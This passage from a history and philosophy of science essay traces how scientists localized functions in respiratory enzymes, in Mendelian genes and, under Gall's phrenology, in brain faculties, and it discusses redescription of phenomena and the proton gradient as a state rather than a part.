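Warburg had argued since 1914 that iron catalyses respiration. He estimated that the iron in his enzyme made up about one part in ten million of the cell, far too little for chemical analysis. So he looked for poisons that stopped respiration reversibly, and inferred from their chemistry what they were attaching to.

In Warburg's scheme the enzyme's iron alternates between two states. Oxygen converts ferrous iron to ferric iron, and the fuel converts it back. Cyanide binds to the ferric iron and stops the fuel from converting it. Carbon monoxide binds to the ferrous iron, where it competes with oxygen, so raising the oxygen pressure weakens carbon monoxide's effect but not cyanide's. Simpler iron catalysts responded to the two poisons in the same way. This suggested that the enzyme was an iron compound, but Warburg thought such evidence could never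 have proved it.

Warburg got much further with light. Chemists had known since 1891 that light splits carbon monoxide from iron compounds, and according to the biographical sketch *Warburg effect(s)*, a visitor named Hill pointed out to him that the poisoning of respiration by carbon monoxide was sensitive to light. In 1926 Warburg and Fritz Kubowitz put cells in a mixture of carbon monoxide and oxygen. Respiration stopped in the dark and resumed whenever they turned on a lamp.

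Warburg then used the lamp to measure the colour of an enzyme he could not see. Each quantum of light that the poisoned enzyme absorbs frees one molecule of carbon monoxide, whatever the wavelength. The enzyme is so dilute that almost all the light passes through the cells, so the number of quanta it absorbs is proportional to the number supplied, *i*, times its absorption coefficient, *β*. The resulting increase in respiration, *W*, is therefore proportional to *iβ*, and for any two wavelengths

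*β*₁/*β*₂ = (*W*₁/*i*₁) / (*W*₂/*i*₂)

If a given number of blue quanta raises respiration five times as much as the same number of yellow quanta, the enzyme absorbs blue light five times as strongly. Warburg and his colleagues measured this effect at 31 wavelengths, from the ultraviolet to the red. They found a tall absorption band in the blue and lower ones in the green and yellow, the pattern of a haemin, an iron pigment of the kind found in blood. They also tested the method on a known haemin catalysing a reaction in a flask, and the calculated spectrum matched the one they measured directly.

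This was very strong evidence about what the enzyme was made of and what it reacted with, but the evidence that it was the enzyme of respiration as a whole was much weaker. Warburg called it the *Atmungsferment*, or respiratory enzyme, a name that the Hungarian biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi (1937), in *The Oxidative Mechanism in Animal Tissues*, attributed to "the one-sidedness of a genius". The case for the name was that cyanide stops respiration entirely, but if respiration has several steps in a row, blocking any of them will stop it.

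Each man's method also hid the step the other was studying. Wieland replaced oxygen with a dye, so he never saw what the reaction with oxygen requires. Warburg measured how fast cells took up oxygen, and that rate falls to zero when the iron is blocked, even if the enzymes that activate hydrogen still work.

Warburg had already shifted his position when Time magazine, reporting his prize in 1931, described a ten-year dispute over whether respiration needs iron at all. He told his Nobel audience that ferric iron would not react with a cell's fuel in a test tube unless he added another, unknown enzyme, which he identified with the hydrogen activation of Wieland and Thunberg.

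### Cyanide and a dye in one vessel

Experiments in the mid-1920s first joined the two accounts. Alfred Fleisch and Szent-Györgyi poisoned tissue with cyanide, which stopped it from taking up oxygen, as Warburg would have predicted. When they then added methylene blue, the tissue began to take up oxygen again, although the cyanide was still there.

The dye bypassed the block by taking hydrogen from the dehydrogenases, which cyanide had not harmed, and giving it directly to oxygen, as colourless methylene blue does in air without any enzyme. Neither rival theory could explain this alone. If the iron enzyme alone drove respiration, a dye should not have rescued poisoned tissue, and if oxygen did not need to be activated, cyanide should not have stopped respiration. Szent-Györgyi later wrote that this work gave the first sign that both hydrogen and oxygen had to be activated, and he summarized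 the result as activated oxygen oxidizing activated hydrogen.

In 1925 David Keilin, a biologist in Cambridge, described a pigment in the cells of animals, yeast and higher plants, which he called cytochrome. He studied it with a microspectroscope, which spreads the light passing through a specimen into its colours, so that a pigment shows up as dark bands. His best material was the flight muscle of honeybees, according to *Cytochrome c Oxidase at Full Thrust*, a review of the enzyme in insects. The bands showed that there were three cytochromes, *a*, *b* and *c*. *Crossed and Linked Histories of Tetrapyrrolic Macrocycles* places their bands at 605, about 565 and 550 nanometres, respectively.

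Charles MacMunn had reported such pigments in 1884. A speaker at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings recalled that two powerful German biochemists had dismissed them as broken-down haemoglobin, and that work on them stopped for more than twenty years. Keilin then observed that the bands change in living tissue. They are strong when cytochrome is reduced, meaning it has received electrons from hydrogen, and they fade when it is oxidized. He saw them fade when oxygen reached the cells and return when it ran out. So something in the cell kept reducing cytochrome, and something else kept using oxygen to oxidize it, as expected of a carrier between Wieland's enzymes and Warburg's.

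In 1931 Warburg allowed that respiration might involve four iron catalysts instead of one, but he thought the bands could equally mean that cytochrome is reduced only when a cell has more activated fuel than usual. His doubt was reasonable, because the bands would also change with respiration if cytochrome were only a side store that fills and empties. Later work on the enzyme counted against this interpretation. By 1937 Szent-Györgyi could report that Warburg's enzyme oxidizes cytochrome and nothing else, and he proposed calling it cytochrome oxidase.

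### Filling in the chain

If those were all the parts, mixing them should have reproduced respiration. In the late 1920s Szent-Györgyi mixed Warburg's enzyme, cytochrome, a food and the dehydrogenase for that food. In his Nobel lecture, *Oxidation, energy transfer, and vitamins*, Szent-Györgyi (1937) recounts that he expected the mixture to take up oxygen, but it did nothing. He and others found that it also needed NAD, the hydrogen carrier in Harden and Young's coenzyme, and a yellow enzyme that also carries hydrogen, but even with these the mixture did not work.

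One clue was that dehydrogenases would pass hydrogen to almost any dye, but usually not to cytochrome. Of the eleven foods Ogston and Green tested, only succinic acid reduced cytochrome. Szent-Györgyi concluded that the missing carriers were succinic acid and its close relatives, which all have four carbon atoms. He had good evidence that they mattered. Minced muscle soon stops respiring in a salt solution, but a little fumaric acid kept it going, and he could recover the acid unchanged afterwards. Malonic acid, which blocks the enzyme that acts on succinic acid, depressed respiration much as cyanide does. When he added the four-carbon acids to his mixture, it took up oxygen at about the normal rate.

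Szent-Györgyi was right that respiration needs these acids and doesn't use them up, but wrong about why. In 1937 Krebs proposed that they belong to a cycle. One of them combines with a fragment of food, and a series of reactions removes the fragment's carbon and hydrogen and restores the original acid. Szent-Györgyi's tests could not distinguish a carrier in a line from a member of a cycle, because both work in trace amounts and are restored afterward. The acids mostly supply the chain with hydrogen, rather than forming a part of it that all hydrogen must pass through.

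Without them, the chain that biochemists settled on runs:

food → NAD → yellow (flavin) enzyme → cytochromes *b*, *c* and *a* → cytochrome oxidase → oxygen

The first carriers in the chain pass on hydrogen, and the cytochromes pass on only its electrons. In 1937 Szent-Györgyi was still unsure whether the three cytochromes act in turn or as alternatives. He thought the chain was long because a cell could not use the energy of hydrogen and oxygen if it came all at once, just as a shopper with one large banknote needs small change. According to *Amazing structure of respirasome*, biochemists had identified nearly all the chain's working groups by the 1960s.

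Wieland was right about the beginning of this chain, where dehydrogenases take hydrogen from food and oxygen doesn't attack the food directly. Warburg was right about the end, where oxygen needs an iron enzyme. Krebs thought their views had never really conflicted and that both men had been "somewhat obstinately imprisoned in their too narrow views". Warburg himself did more than anyone to identify the cell's own hydrogen acceptors, NAD and the flavins, and so answered his own objection to methylene blue. Two of Wieland's favourite dehydrogenases, which chemists of the time believed to be free of metal, turned out to contain iron. In a lecture in Basel in 1947, Wieland described cytochrome and its oxidase as the normal route to oxygen.

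Warburg's enzyme is now known as cytochrome *a*₃, part of cytochrome oxidase, one of the large protein complexes of the respiratory chain. Oxygen, carbon monoxide and cyanide bind to its iron. Warburg had correctly identified a real component and its chemistry before anyone could isolate it. But he gave it too large a role, since it receives electrons from cytochrome and does not react with food directly.

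The description of respiration also changed. Biochemists had thought of it as the burning of carbon, with carbon dioxide as the main product. Szent-Györgyi said in his Nobel lecture that the body really has only one fuel, hydrogen, and that a carbohydrate is essentially a packet of it.

### The intermediate that nobody found

The chain accounted for how hydrogen reaches oxygen, but not for how the energy released ends up in ATP. Oxidative phosphorylation, the making of ATP with that energy, supplies about 95 per cent of the energy of organisms that live on oxygen. Biochemists already had a model in fermentation, where oxidizing a sugar yields a phosphate compound used to make ATP, so it was natural to expect something similar in the chain. In 1953 E. C. Slater proposed a general scheme in which some carriers, when oxidized, form an energy-rich compound that drives the making of ATP.

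Laboratories searched for that compound for two decades. In *David Keilin's Respiratory Chain Concept and Its Chemiosmotic Consequences*, the British biochemist Peter Mitchell (1978) recalls that one proposed intermediate after another failed, while the hypotheses needed to save the idea became almost unintelligible to outsiders. Mitchell was not a neutral witness, since he was describing his opponents' work in his Nobel lecture. But nobody found the compound, and some odd facts remained unexplained. Dinitrophenol, several chemically unrelated substances, and treatments that broke the membrane containing the chain all stopped ATP production while letting the chain run at full speed.

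In 1961 Mitchell proposed that there was no such compound. He argued that as hydrogen and electrons pass along the chain, it moves protons, which are hydrogen atoms without their electrons, across the membrane. The membrane is closed and barely lets protons through, so they build up on one side. They flow back through a separate enzyme, ATP synthase, which uses the flow to make ATP. A fourth component exchanges other substances across the membrane, which keeps the membrane from bursting. On this account, any substance that carries protons through the membrane, whatever its chemistry, should stop the chain from driving ATP production, and so should a hole in the membrane.

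The force on the protons comes partly from the voltage across the membrane and partly from the difference in acidity. In millivolts, and counting both as positive when they push protons back in,

force = voltage + 60 × (difference in pH)

With a membrane voltage of 150 millivolts and a pH difference of 0.8, the proton-motive force is about 200 millivolts. At that force, a mole of protons crossing the membrane releases about 19 kilojoules. Making a mole of ATP in a cell takes about 50 kilojoules, so on average at least 2.6 protons must return for each ATP. A gradient allows this ratio to be a fraction, as a chemical intermediate would not, because the synthase draws on protons from the whole chain.

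Mitchell got some of the details wrong at first, including the direction in which the protons move, and his postulates had almost no experimental support when he published them. In 1966 André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe soaked chloroplast membranes, which make ATP in a similar way in plants, in acid and then moved them quickly to an alkaline solution. The membranes made ATP in the dark, with no electrons flowing. In 1974 Efraim Racker and Walther Stoeckenius built artificial vesicles containing ATP synthase from beef heart and a light-driven proton pump from a bacterium. The vesicles made ATP when the light was on. They had no respiratory chain, so an energy-rich compound belonging to the chain could not have been responsible.

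### Whether a gradient is a part

The chain is linked to ATP by a proton gradient, which is a difference between the two sides of a membrane. Biochemists had been looking for a substance. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Explanation*, a mechanism performs its function through its parts, their operations and their organization, and each operation involves at least one part. The gradient resembles a part in some ways. It has a location, a measurable size and effects, and Jagendorf and Uribe could impose it from outside and get ATP.

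But a proton gradient cannot be isolated and stored, because it exists only while a closed membrane separates two solutions and something keeps pumping protons across it. A hole anywhere in the membrane abolishes it. The pressure difference between a refrigerator's two coils is similar. The compressor maintains it, the narrow tube lets the pressure drop, and a leak at any point destroys the difference. An engineer listing the refrigerator's parts would include the tube but not the pressure. It makes more sense to treat the proton gradient in the same way, as a state that the parts maintain together. The chain pumps protons, the membrane holds them back, and the synthase makes ATP. Bechtel makes a related point about how cells use phosphates to carry energy, where the explanation includes how the reactions are organized as well as the reactions themselves.

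This also helps explain why the search lasted so long. Grinding cells and purifying the extract had worked very well for fermentation, whose enzymes work in solution, but it can destroy a gradient by breaking the membrane. Mitchell adds that people who studied membranes rarely talked to those who studied metabolism.

Old localizations can persist after the theory changes. Bechtel and Abrahamsen explain the maximum yield of ATP per unit of oxygen by saying that oxidative phosphorylation occurs three times along the sequence of reactions. On Mitchell's account, three assemblies in the chain pump protons, but ATP is not made at any of them.

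The gradient is not itself a component, but the chain and the synthase affect each other almost entirely through it, so researchers can study either one alone if they know the force it works with or against. The system is still integrated, because the synthase also affects the chain. When a cell uses little ATP, fewer protons return through the synthase, the gradient steepens and the chain slows down. Mitchell reports that research went much faster once laboratories began to study the chain, the synthase, the exchangers and the membrane as separate systems, after years of treating the chain and ATP production as one.

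## Mendelian genetics: from one factor per trait to one gene per enzyme

Early geneticists could only breed organisms and count the offspring, whereas biochemists could grind up a cell, poison it or shine a lamp on it. The geneticists inferred hidden hereditary "factors" from the proportions of offspring with each trait. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen renamed these factors genes in 1909. Geneticists usually assigned a factor's function based on the trait that had led them to it.

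Gregor Mendel crossed yellow-seeded peas with green-seeded ones. All the first-generation seeds were yellow, and the second generation had about three yellow seeds for each green one. The usual explanation is that every plant has two copies of a factor and passes one of them, at random, to each offspring. One copy of the yellow version is enough to make a seed yellow, so yellow is *dominant* and green *recessive*. Each first-generation plant has one copy of each version, so a second-generation seed has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of getting the green version from both parents.

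In *Making sense of Mendelian genes*, Radick (2020) attributes this account largely to William Bateson and his Cambridge school, who worked it out between 1900 and 1910. Mendel had deliberately chosen varieties with clear-cut traits that didn't vary with their surroundings. Geneticists began to speak of "unit characters", as if each visible trait could be localized directly to a factor of its own. Bateson's own crosses soon produced results that didn't fit this view.

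### Purple flowers from two white parents

Bateson and Reginald Punnett crossed fowls with a "rose" comb and fowls with a "pea" comb. All the chicks grew a third shape, called walnut. When they bred the walnut birds together, they got walnut, rose, pea and plain single combs in the ratio 9:3:3:1, although neither original breed had a single comb. Two genes explain this. Each has a dominant version that three quarters of the grandchildren inherit, so 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 have both and are walnut, 3/16 have only rose, 3/16 have only pea, and 1/16 have neither and are single.

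The names of the factors now made little sense. The "pea" factor produced a pea comb when the rose factor was absent, but helped to make a walnut comb when both were present.

Bateson and Punnett crossed two pure-breeding white varieties of sweet pea, and the offspring were purple. In the next generation, about nine plants had coloured flowers for every seven with white ones. The purple offspring can be explained if a plant needs working versions of two genes, *C* and *P*, to make any colour. One white parent would then be *CCpp* and the other *ccPP*, where *c* and *p* are the versions that don't work. Their offspring would all be *CcPp*, with one working copy of each gene, so they would be coloured.

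If the two genes pass to the offspring independently, a plant in the next generation has a 3/4 chance of at least one *C* and a 3/4 chance of at least one *P*:

coloured = 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16

white = 1 − 9/16 = 7/16

A breeder can check this by self-fertilizing the coloured plants. Of every nine, one (*CCPP*) should breed true, four should give 3:1 again, and four should give 9:7.

Now suppose the breeder happens to start with varieties that already share the same version of one of the genes.

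| Parents | Second generation | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| *CCpp* × *ccPP* | 9 coloured : 7 white | Colour needs two genes |
| *CCPP* × *ccPP* | 3 coloured : 1 white | *C* is the gene for colour |
| *CCPP* × *CCpp* | 3 coloured : 1 white | *P* is the gene for colour |
| *CCpp* × *ccpp* | all white | *C* has nothing to do with colour |

In the second row every plant has two copies of *P*, so only *C* can make a difference, and the count matches what Mendel found in his peas. Counting more plants wouldn't expose the mistake of treating *C* as the only gene for flower colour. Two careful breeders working from different stocks could each have perfect data and still name different genes as "the" gene.

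Bateson introduced *epistasis* for cases in which one gene masks another, as *pp* masks *C* in the last row. Geneticists now use it more broadly for any case in which the effect of one gene depends on which version of another gene the organism has. A broken gene is a natural ablation, and the table shows how much its effect can depend on the state of the rest of the system.

### Wheat, rats and flies

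The Swedish plant breeder Herman Nilsson-Ehle found the opposite arrangement in wheat. When he crossed red-grained and white-grained varieties, the second generation had red-to-white ratios of 3:1 in some cases, 15:1 in others and 63:1 in a few. These ratios are expected if one, two or three genes can each make the grain red on its own. A second-generation plant is white only if it lacks the red version of every gene, which has probability (1/4)ⁿ for *n* genes.

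The shade also deepens with the number of red versions a plant carries. With three genes that number runs from 0 to 6, in the proportions 1:6:15:20:15:6:1, so the grains range from white to dark red, with most in the middle. An apparently smooth range can therefore come from genes that behave exactly as Mendel's did. The wheat genes compensate for one another, so the grain stays red if one of the three is broken. Small samples can also mislead, since a breeder who raised only 50 plants from a 63:1 cross would have about a 45 per cent chance of seeing no white grain.

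William Castle, at Harvard, defended the single factor longer than most, using experiments on hooded rats. These rats are white with a dark head and a dark stripe down the back. When Castle crossed them with wild rats, the coat pattern behaved as a single recessive trait. *Piebald Rats and Selection* (Castle and Phillips, 1914) describes breeding the darkest hooded rats together in one line and the whitest in another. Eventually one line was nearly all dark above and the other nearly all white. Each line still showed single-gene inheritance when crossed with wild rats. Castle reasoned that if one gene made the coat pattern and the pattern had changed, selection must have changed the gene itself.

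Castle's critics, among them Hermann Muller, replied that the gene had stayed the same and that selection had collected *modifier genes*, which alter how strongly another gene's effect shows. Castle had some reason to distrust this, since any result can be explained by assuming enough unseen modifiers. But the idea could be tested. Suppose a breeder crosses both lines with wild rats, recovers hooded animals among the grandchildren, and repeats the process. Each round replaces, on average, half of what remains of the line's other genes, so only an eighth is left after three. The two lines should stay different if the hooded gene itself had changed, but the difference should fade if it lay in modifiers.

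Castle ran the test and reported the crosses in *Studies of Heredity in Rabbits, Rats, and Mice* (1919). The hooded rats from the two lines became much more alike, and Castle gave up his claim that the gene had changed.

In fruit flies, the assumption failed in the opposite direction, because a single mutation often changes several seemingly unrelated traits. Geneticists call this *pleiotropy*. The mutation that gives flies stunted "vestigial" wings also shrinks the small balancing organs behind the wings, and the one that turns the eyes white also alters the shape of an organ in which females store sperm. Geneticists had named these genes after the effect they noticed first.

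### The Morgan school's narrower claim

By 1915 Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University knew of about 25 genes that affect eye colour in fruit flies. That year Morgan and three of his students, Alfred Sturtevant, Muller and Calvin Bridges, published *The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity*. They wrote that "unit character" deserved its growing disrepute. They explained that when they called a mutation the cause of pink eyes, they meant that it was the one factor that differed between a pink-eyed fly and an otherwise identical fly, not that it made an eye pink by itself.

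As Radick shows, they applied this consistently, even to the environment. They discussed two kinds of primrose, one with red flowers and one with white flowers at 20 °C. At 30 °C, both flower white. So the lasting difference between the two kinds is in how they respond to temperature, and it appears as a difference in colour only at the lower temperature. They also allowed that the environment might determine sex in some animals, in the same sense that a chromosome does in flies.

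The philosopher Kenneth Waters made this reading more exact in *Causes that Make a Difference* (2007). On his account, many things could change a fly's eyes, but only some of them actually vary in a given population, and a geneticist who singles out a gene is identifying what varied there. In the sweet pea table, what varies is *C* in the second row and *P* in the third. The two breeders don't disagree, because each is right about the plants in their own greenhouse.

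This rescued the localization of differences between organisms, but not of the traits themselves. The Morgan school had very good evidence about where genes are. Morgan (1915), in *Localization of the Hereditary Material in the Germ Cells*, argued that it could hardly be coincidence that organisms have two representatives of each hereditary character and two of each kind of chromosome. Sturtevant had already worked out the order of several genes along a chromosome from how often flies inherited them together. The group could therefore locate the genetic difference between a red-eyed fly and a white-eyed one, but they could not locate the process that makes an eye red, and they no longer claimed to.

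That shifted the question from how traits are made to why they differ between individuals. A cut thermostat wire can be the whole cause of the difference between two refrigerators and explain almost nothing about how either one cools food. Morgan's group said openly that they were leaving the first question to embryologists. But the phrase "a gene for pink eyes" continued to suggest the older idea of one factor per trait to people who had never read the qualifications.

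### An extra eye and a chain of reactions

George Beadle, an American geneticist, and Boris Ephrussi, an embryologist, took up the question that Morgan's group had set aside. In Paris in 1935 they transplanted the bud of a future eye from one fruit fly larva into the body of another, where it grew into an extra eye. Beadle (1958), in *Genes and chemical reactions in Neurospora*, recalls that an authority on fly development at the Sorbonne had told them their prospects were terrible.

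Beadle and Ephrussi began with the mutation vermilion because Sturtevant had noticed that, in flies with a patchwork of vermilion and normal tissue, the vermilion eye tissue often looked normal, as if a substance had seeped into it from its neighbours. They tested all 26 known eye-colour mutants and found only one other, cinnabar, that clearly behaved the same way. Both mutants have bright-red eyes because they lack the brown pigment of normal flies, and eyes from both made the pigment when grown in a normal host.

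Beadle and Ephrussi then transplanted each kind of eye into the other kind of fly to find out whether both kinds of fly lacked the same substance.

| | Cinnabar eye in vermilion fly | Vermilion eye in cinnabar fly |
|---|---|---|
| If both lack the same substance | stays bright red | stays bright red |
| If they lack two unrelated substances | becomes normal | becomes normal |
| What happened | stayed bright red | became normal |

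The result puzzled them, and they explained it by supposing that the two substances lie on one path:

precursor → substance 1 → substance 2 → brown pigment

Vermilion flies can't carry out the first step, and cinnabar flies can't carry out the second. A cinnabar fly therefore makes substance 1 but can't convert it to substance 2. A vermilion eye growing in that fly takes up substance 1 and carries out the second step itself. A cinnabar eye in a vermilion fly gets neither substance, and couldn't use substance 1 if it did. Researchers used similar reasoning when they restarted cyanide-poisoned tissue with a dye, since in both cases they supplied something from beyond the blocked step. Chemists later identified the two substances as kynurenine and 3-hydroxykynurenine, which flies make from tryptophan, a common constituent of protein.

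The English physician Archibald Garrod had reached the same idea decades earlier. People with alcaptonuria pass urine that blackens in air because it contains homogentisic acid. Garrod argued by 1908 that inheriting two defective copies of one gene leaves them without the enzyme that splits this acid. He also gathered much evidence that they excrete more of the acid, almost in proportion, when fed the substances the body makes it from. Geneticists took little notice, and Beadle admits that he and Ephrussi hadn't read Garrod either.

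Identifying the eye substances took years. In *Genetic Control of Biochemical Reactions in Neurospora* (1941), Beadle and the biochemist Edward Tatum gave a general reason why work on visible traits is so slow. Such traits, especially changes of shape, probably depend on systems of reactions too complex to analyse, and geneticists can study only mutations that aren't lethal. So Beadle and Tatum reversed the procedure and looked for mutations that block reactions chemists already understood.

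Beadle and Tatum used the bread mould *Neurospora*, which grows on sugar, salts and one vitamin, biotin, and makes everything else it needs. They irradiated spores, crossed the resulting mould with a normal strain, and grew single spores from the cross on a rich medium with added vitamins and amino acids. Then they moved a little of each culture to a medium with only sugar, salts and biotin. A strain that grew on the rich medium but not on this one could no longer make something it needed, and they could identify the missing substance by adding candidates one at a time.

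Beadle was so worried about losing heart that he and Tatum prepared more than a thousand cultures before testing any. The 299th spore needed vitamin B6, and the 1,085th needed B1. Dozens more mutants followed. *Neurospora* keeps the eight spores from one round of sexual division together in a sac, so Beadle and Tatum could check directly that one gene was responsible. When they crossed a mutant with the normal strain, each sac held four mutant spores and four normal ones.

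### Redescribing the phenomenon

Between Bateson and Beadle, geneticists twice changed what they took genes to explain. Bateson's generation began with traits, Morgan's group turned to differences between individuals, and Beadle and Tatum turned to the enzymes that carry out particular reactions. *Reconstituting phenomena* distinguishes moving up to a more abstract question about differences, as Morgan's group did, from moving down towards the parts of the original phenomenon, as Beadle and Tatum did.

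A complex localization keeps the original description of the activity to be explained. In a redescription, researchers find that the part does something other than what they had thought, and they use the part to explain this smaller or different activity instead. The original activity then becomes the joint result of many such contributions. Bechtel and Richardson treat redescription as a normal part of discovery, because researchers also learn what needs explaining as they develop an explanation.

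Allowing this is risky, because anyone can save a failed localization by narrowing the part's function until the claim can't be wrong. If the function of gene *C* is defined as whatever gene *C* turns out to do, then localizing that function to gene *C* teaches geneticists nothing.

The philosopher Carl Craver holds that if two different mechanisms produce what researchers had taken for one phenomenon, they have lumped two phenomena together and should separate them. Colaço (2020), in *Recharacterizing Scientific Phenomena*, thinks finding a second mechanism is only a reason to suspend judgement and investigate further, because two mechanisms can produce the same effect under the same conditions. His example is long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between nerve cells. Neuroscientists learned that it depends on one kind of receptor in some parts of the brain and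 not in others, but they split it into several phenomena only after finding that different kinds of stimulation set off the different forms.

Colaço's rule doesn't fit genetics exactly, because geneticists had described the flies' vermilion eyes correctly and revised only their account of what the gene does. But we can still apply his demand that the evidence for the new description come from somewhere other than the wish to keep the old claim. Enzymes provide such evidence because a chemist can measure one without knowing anything about the crosses. About fifty years after Garrod's proposal, biochemists showed that the liver of a person with alcaptonuria does lack the enzyme he had in mind.

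A fruitful redescription also explains the results that were problems for the old account. If *C* and *P* each provide an enzyme for a different step in making one pigment, losing either leaves the flower white, which explains the 9:7 ratio. The enzyme account also explains pleiotropy, because the product of one reaction may be used in several parts of the body. Morgan's redescription was sound but explained less. Under it, the odd ratios were no longer a problem, but it didn't explain why those particular genes interact.

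Finally, the new claim has to be open to disproof, and one gene, one enzyme was harder to disprove than it looked. Beadle says that the hypothesis came before the mould experiments and that he and Tatum never doubted they would find their mutants. Max Delbrück objected in 1946 that the method could hardly find evidence against the hypothesis, because a mutation that disrupted several functions at once would probably kill the mould even on the rich medium and so go unseen.

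Norman Horowitz and Urs Leupold answered Delbrück's objection, the strongest raised against the hypothesis, by studying mutants that fail only at higher temperatures. Researchers can keep these mutants alive at a lower temperature whatever the mutation has damaged. In the bacterium *E. coli*, most of them still grew at the higher temperature on a rich medium, so the hidden class was too small to overturn the hypothesis.

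Tatum and Beadle (1945), in *Biochemical Genetics of Neurospora*, described one case that was awkward for the idea of one gene per enzyme, a strain in which a single mutation created a need for two amino acids, isoleucine and valine. They suggested that the two are so alike chemically that the mould makes them by related routes. This explanation defended that idea, but others could test it, and biochemists later found that the same enzymes carry out matching steps in both pathways.

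### One gene, several proteins, and traits with thousands of variants

The one gene, one enzyme hypothesis was itself a localization, since it attributed all of an enzyme's characteristics to one gene. Biologists revised it because many proteins are not enzymes and some consist of several chains. Haemoglobin, for instance, has two kinds of chain, each with its own gene, so the rule became one gene, one chain.

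In 1977 the groups of Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts found that the coding parts of a gene can be separated by stretches that the cell cuts out of the RNA copy before making the protein. According to *Isoforms in action*, this ended the simple picture of one DNA sequence read straight through into one protein. Cells can also cut RNA from the same gene in more than one way. Yeast makes two proteins from its gene *PTC7*, one from RNA with such a stretch removed and one from RNA with it left in, according to *The emergence of the postgenomic gene*. *p53 Proteoforms and Intrinsic Disorder* compares 20,000 to 25,000 human protein-coding genes with more than two million proteins. The protein count depends heavily on how one counts, since it includes proteins that the cell has chemically modified after making them.

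A few visible traits, such as Huntington's disease, depend on a single gene, but most involve more genes than kernel color in Nilsson-Ehle's wheat. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues compared the genomes of 5.4 million people and found about 12,000 common variants associated with slight differences in height. The variants cluster in segments that cover about a fifth of the genome. They are linked to differences between people, in Morgan's sense, and no single one is a gene for height.

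In 2025 Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues used the complete DNA sequences of nearly 350,000 British volunteers to study height and 33 other traits and diseases. Family studies had estimated the heritability of these traits, which is the share of the variation between people that comes from inherited differences. On average, the variants the team could measure accounted for about 88 per cent of that estimate. So most of the inherited difference is in the DNA, where Morgan's successors would have looked for it, and it is spread over a very large number of places. About four fifths of the rare variants' contribution came from DNA outside the protein-coding sequences. Variants there do not change the make-up of any protein, and probably act mostly by altering how much of a protein a cell makes, and when.

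## Gall: mental faculties as organs of the brain

The geneticists who spoke of unit characters gave each visible trait its own factor. A century earlier, the German physician Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828) had similarly held that people's talents and characters come from separate faculties, such as pride, cunning and a sense of melody, each with its own organ in the brain. His followers turned this doctrine into phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the head.

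Scholars had assigned mental powers to parts of the head since antiquity. Medieval writers usually put sensation and imagination in the front cavities of the brain, reason in the middle ones and memory at the back. According to the historian Robert Young, in *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, Gall was the first to study either the faculties or their locations empirically. Gall thought the old faculties were useless for explaining how people differ. Everyone has perception, memory and judgment, just as every object has weight, and knowing that an object has weight doesn't help a naturalist tell gold from copper. He wanted faculties that would explain why one person excels at music and another at arithmetic.

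Gall's final list had 27 faculties, which Flourens gives in full in *Phrenology Examined*. It runs from the instinct of propagation, love of offspring and self-defence, through the sense of property, vanity and memory for words, to poetic talent, religion and firmness. Each faculty had its own perception, memory and judgment. Memory for tunes belonged to the faculty of music, so a person could remember tunes well and faces badly.

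Gall could infer a talent from a bump on the skull only if the talent came from a single faculty, that faculty had a single organ, a stronger faculty had a larger organ, and a larger organ pushed the skull outward.

### Widows, thieves and stallions

Gall began with an observation he had made at school and again at university, that the classmates who learned by heart most easily had large, prominent eyes. He later reasoned that an organ of verbal memory lay behind the eyes and pushed them forward when it was large. He then looked for other outstanding people in schools, prisons and asylums, and collected skulls and casts of heads. By 1796 he was lecturing in Vienna on the many organs of the mind. His assistant Johann Spurzheim wrote that Gall had not begun to examine the structure of the brain by 1800.

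Gall studied the sense of property in a gang of boys who ran errands for him. W. W. Norton's *Franz Joseph Gall*, a textbook chapter, recounts that some of them bragged about petty theft and others disliked it. Gall felt their heads and found that the thieves had a prominence above and in front of the ears, where the honest boys were flat. Comparing the two groups was better than looking only at thieves, but Gall used the same boys to form the idea and to support it. Two small groups will also differ somewhere if you compare them at enough places on the skull.

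Gall had the most evidence for the reproductive drive, which he placed in the cerebellum, at the lower back of the brain. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* (Eling and Finger, 2019) traces how he built the case. A young widow suffered convulsive attacks that ended in sexual excitement, and Gall felt heat and a bulge in her neck while supporting it. He then noted that stallions and bulls have thicker necks than geldings and oxen, that animals castrated young keep thin necks, and that people with little interest in sex had a small cerebellum, judging by the distance between the bony knobs behind their ears.

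Eling and Finger credit Gall with combining many kinds of evidence, but most of it relied on a doubtful method, judging the cerebellum from the neck and the back of the head. Male hormones thicken the neck muscles, which would explain the bulls and stallions without involving the brain. Gall considered the role of the muscles and dismissed it. When some anatomists reported that the human cerebellum is fully developed by the age of two, more than a decade before the drive appears, he replied that his own observations showed otherwise. He also rejected Flourens's finding that birds without a cerebellum staggered as if drunk.

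With 27 faculties, he could explain almost any misfit. If a generous man had a large organ of property, a large organ of benevolence might be holding it in check, or disease might have weakened it. Suppose a phrenologist calls an organ large when it is in the top fifth of the population, and could plausibly name any of five other faculties as restraining theft. If the organs vary independently, the chance that at least one of the five is large is

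1 − (4/5)⁵ ≈ 0.67

So Gall's theory could explain away two thirds of the generous people with a thief's bump, even without appealing to disease. His followers went further. When a cast of the right side of Napoleon's skull did not match his character, one of them said that the left side, of which no cast existed, had been dominant. When Descartes's skull proved deficient in the region for reason, some concluded that people had overrated his reasoning.

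Gall sometimes revised his faculties. Eling and Finger (2019), in *Franz Joseph Gall's non‐cortical faculties and their organs*, compared accounts of his lectures from before he settled in Paris in 1807, and found lists of 22, 30 and 27 faculties. Some of these accounts came from people who had never heard him speak, so the exact counts are unreliable. But several listeners agreed that he once placed some of the organs in the brainstem, including one for the choice of food, which he later dropped. He moved what he had said about diet into the "carnivorous instinct", a faculty that also covered murder. He could redraw the boundaries this freely because he had no independent way to check where one faculty ended and the next began.

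### A test of the bumps

Three Oxford researchers, Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi, tested the doctrine with modern data, partly as a joke, in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (2018). They used magnetic resonance scans of 5,724 people aged 45 to 78 from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Most imaging researchers remove the scalp from their scans and keep the brain, but they kept the scalp and measured how sharply it curved at 40,962 points on each head, averaging over patches about half a fingertip wide.

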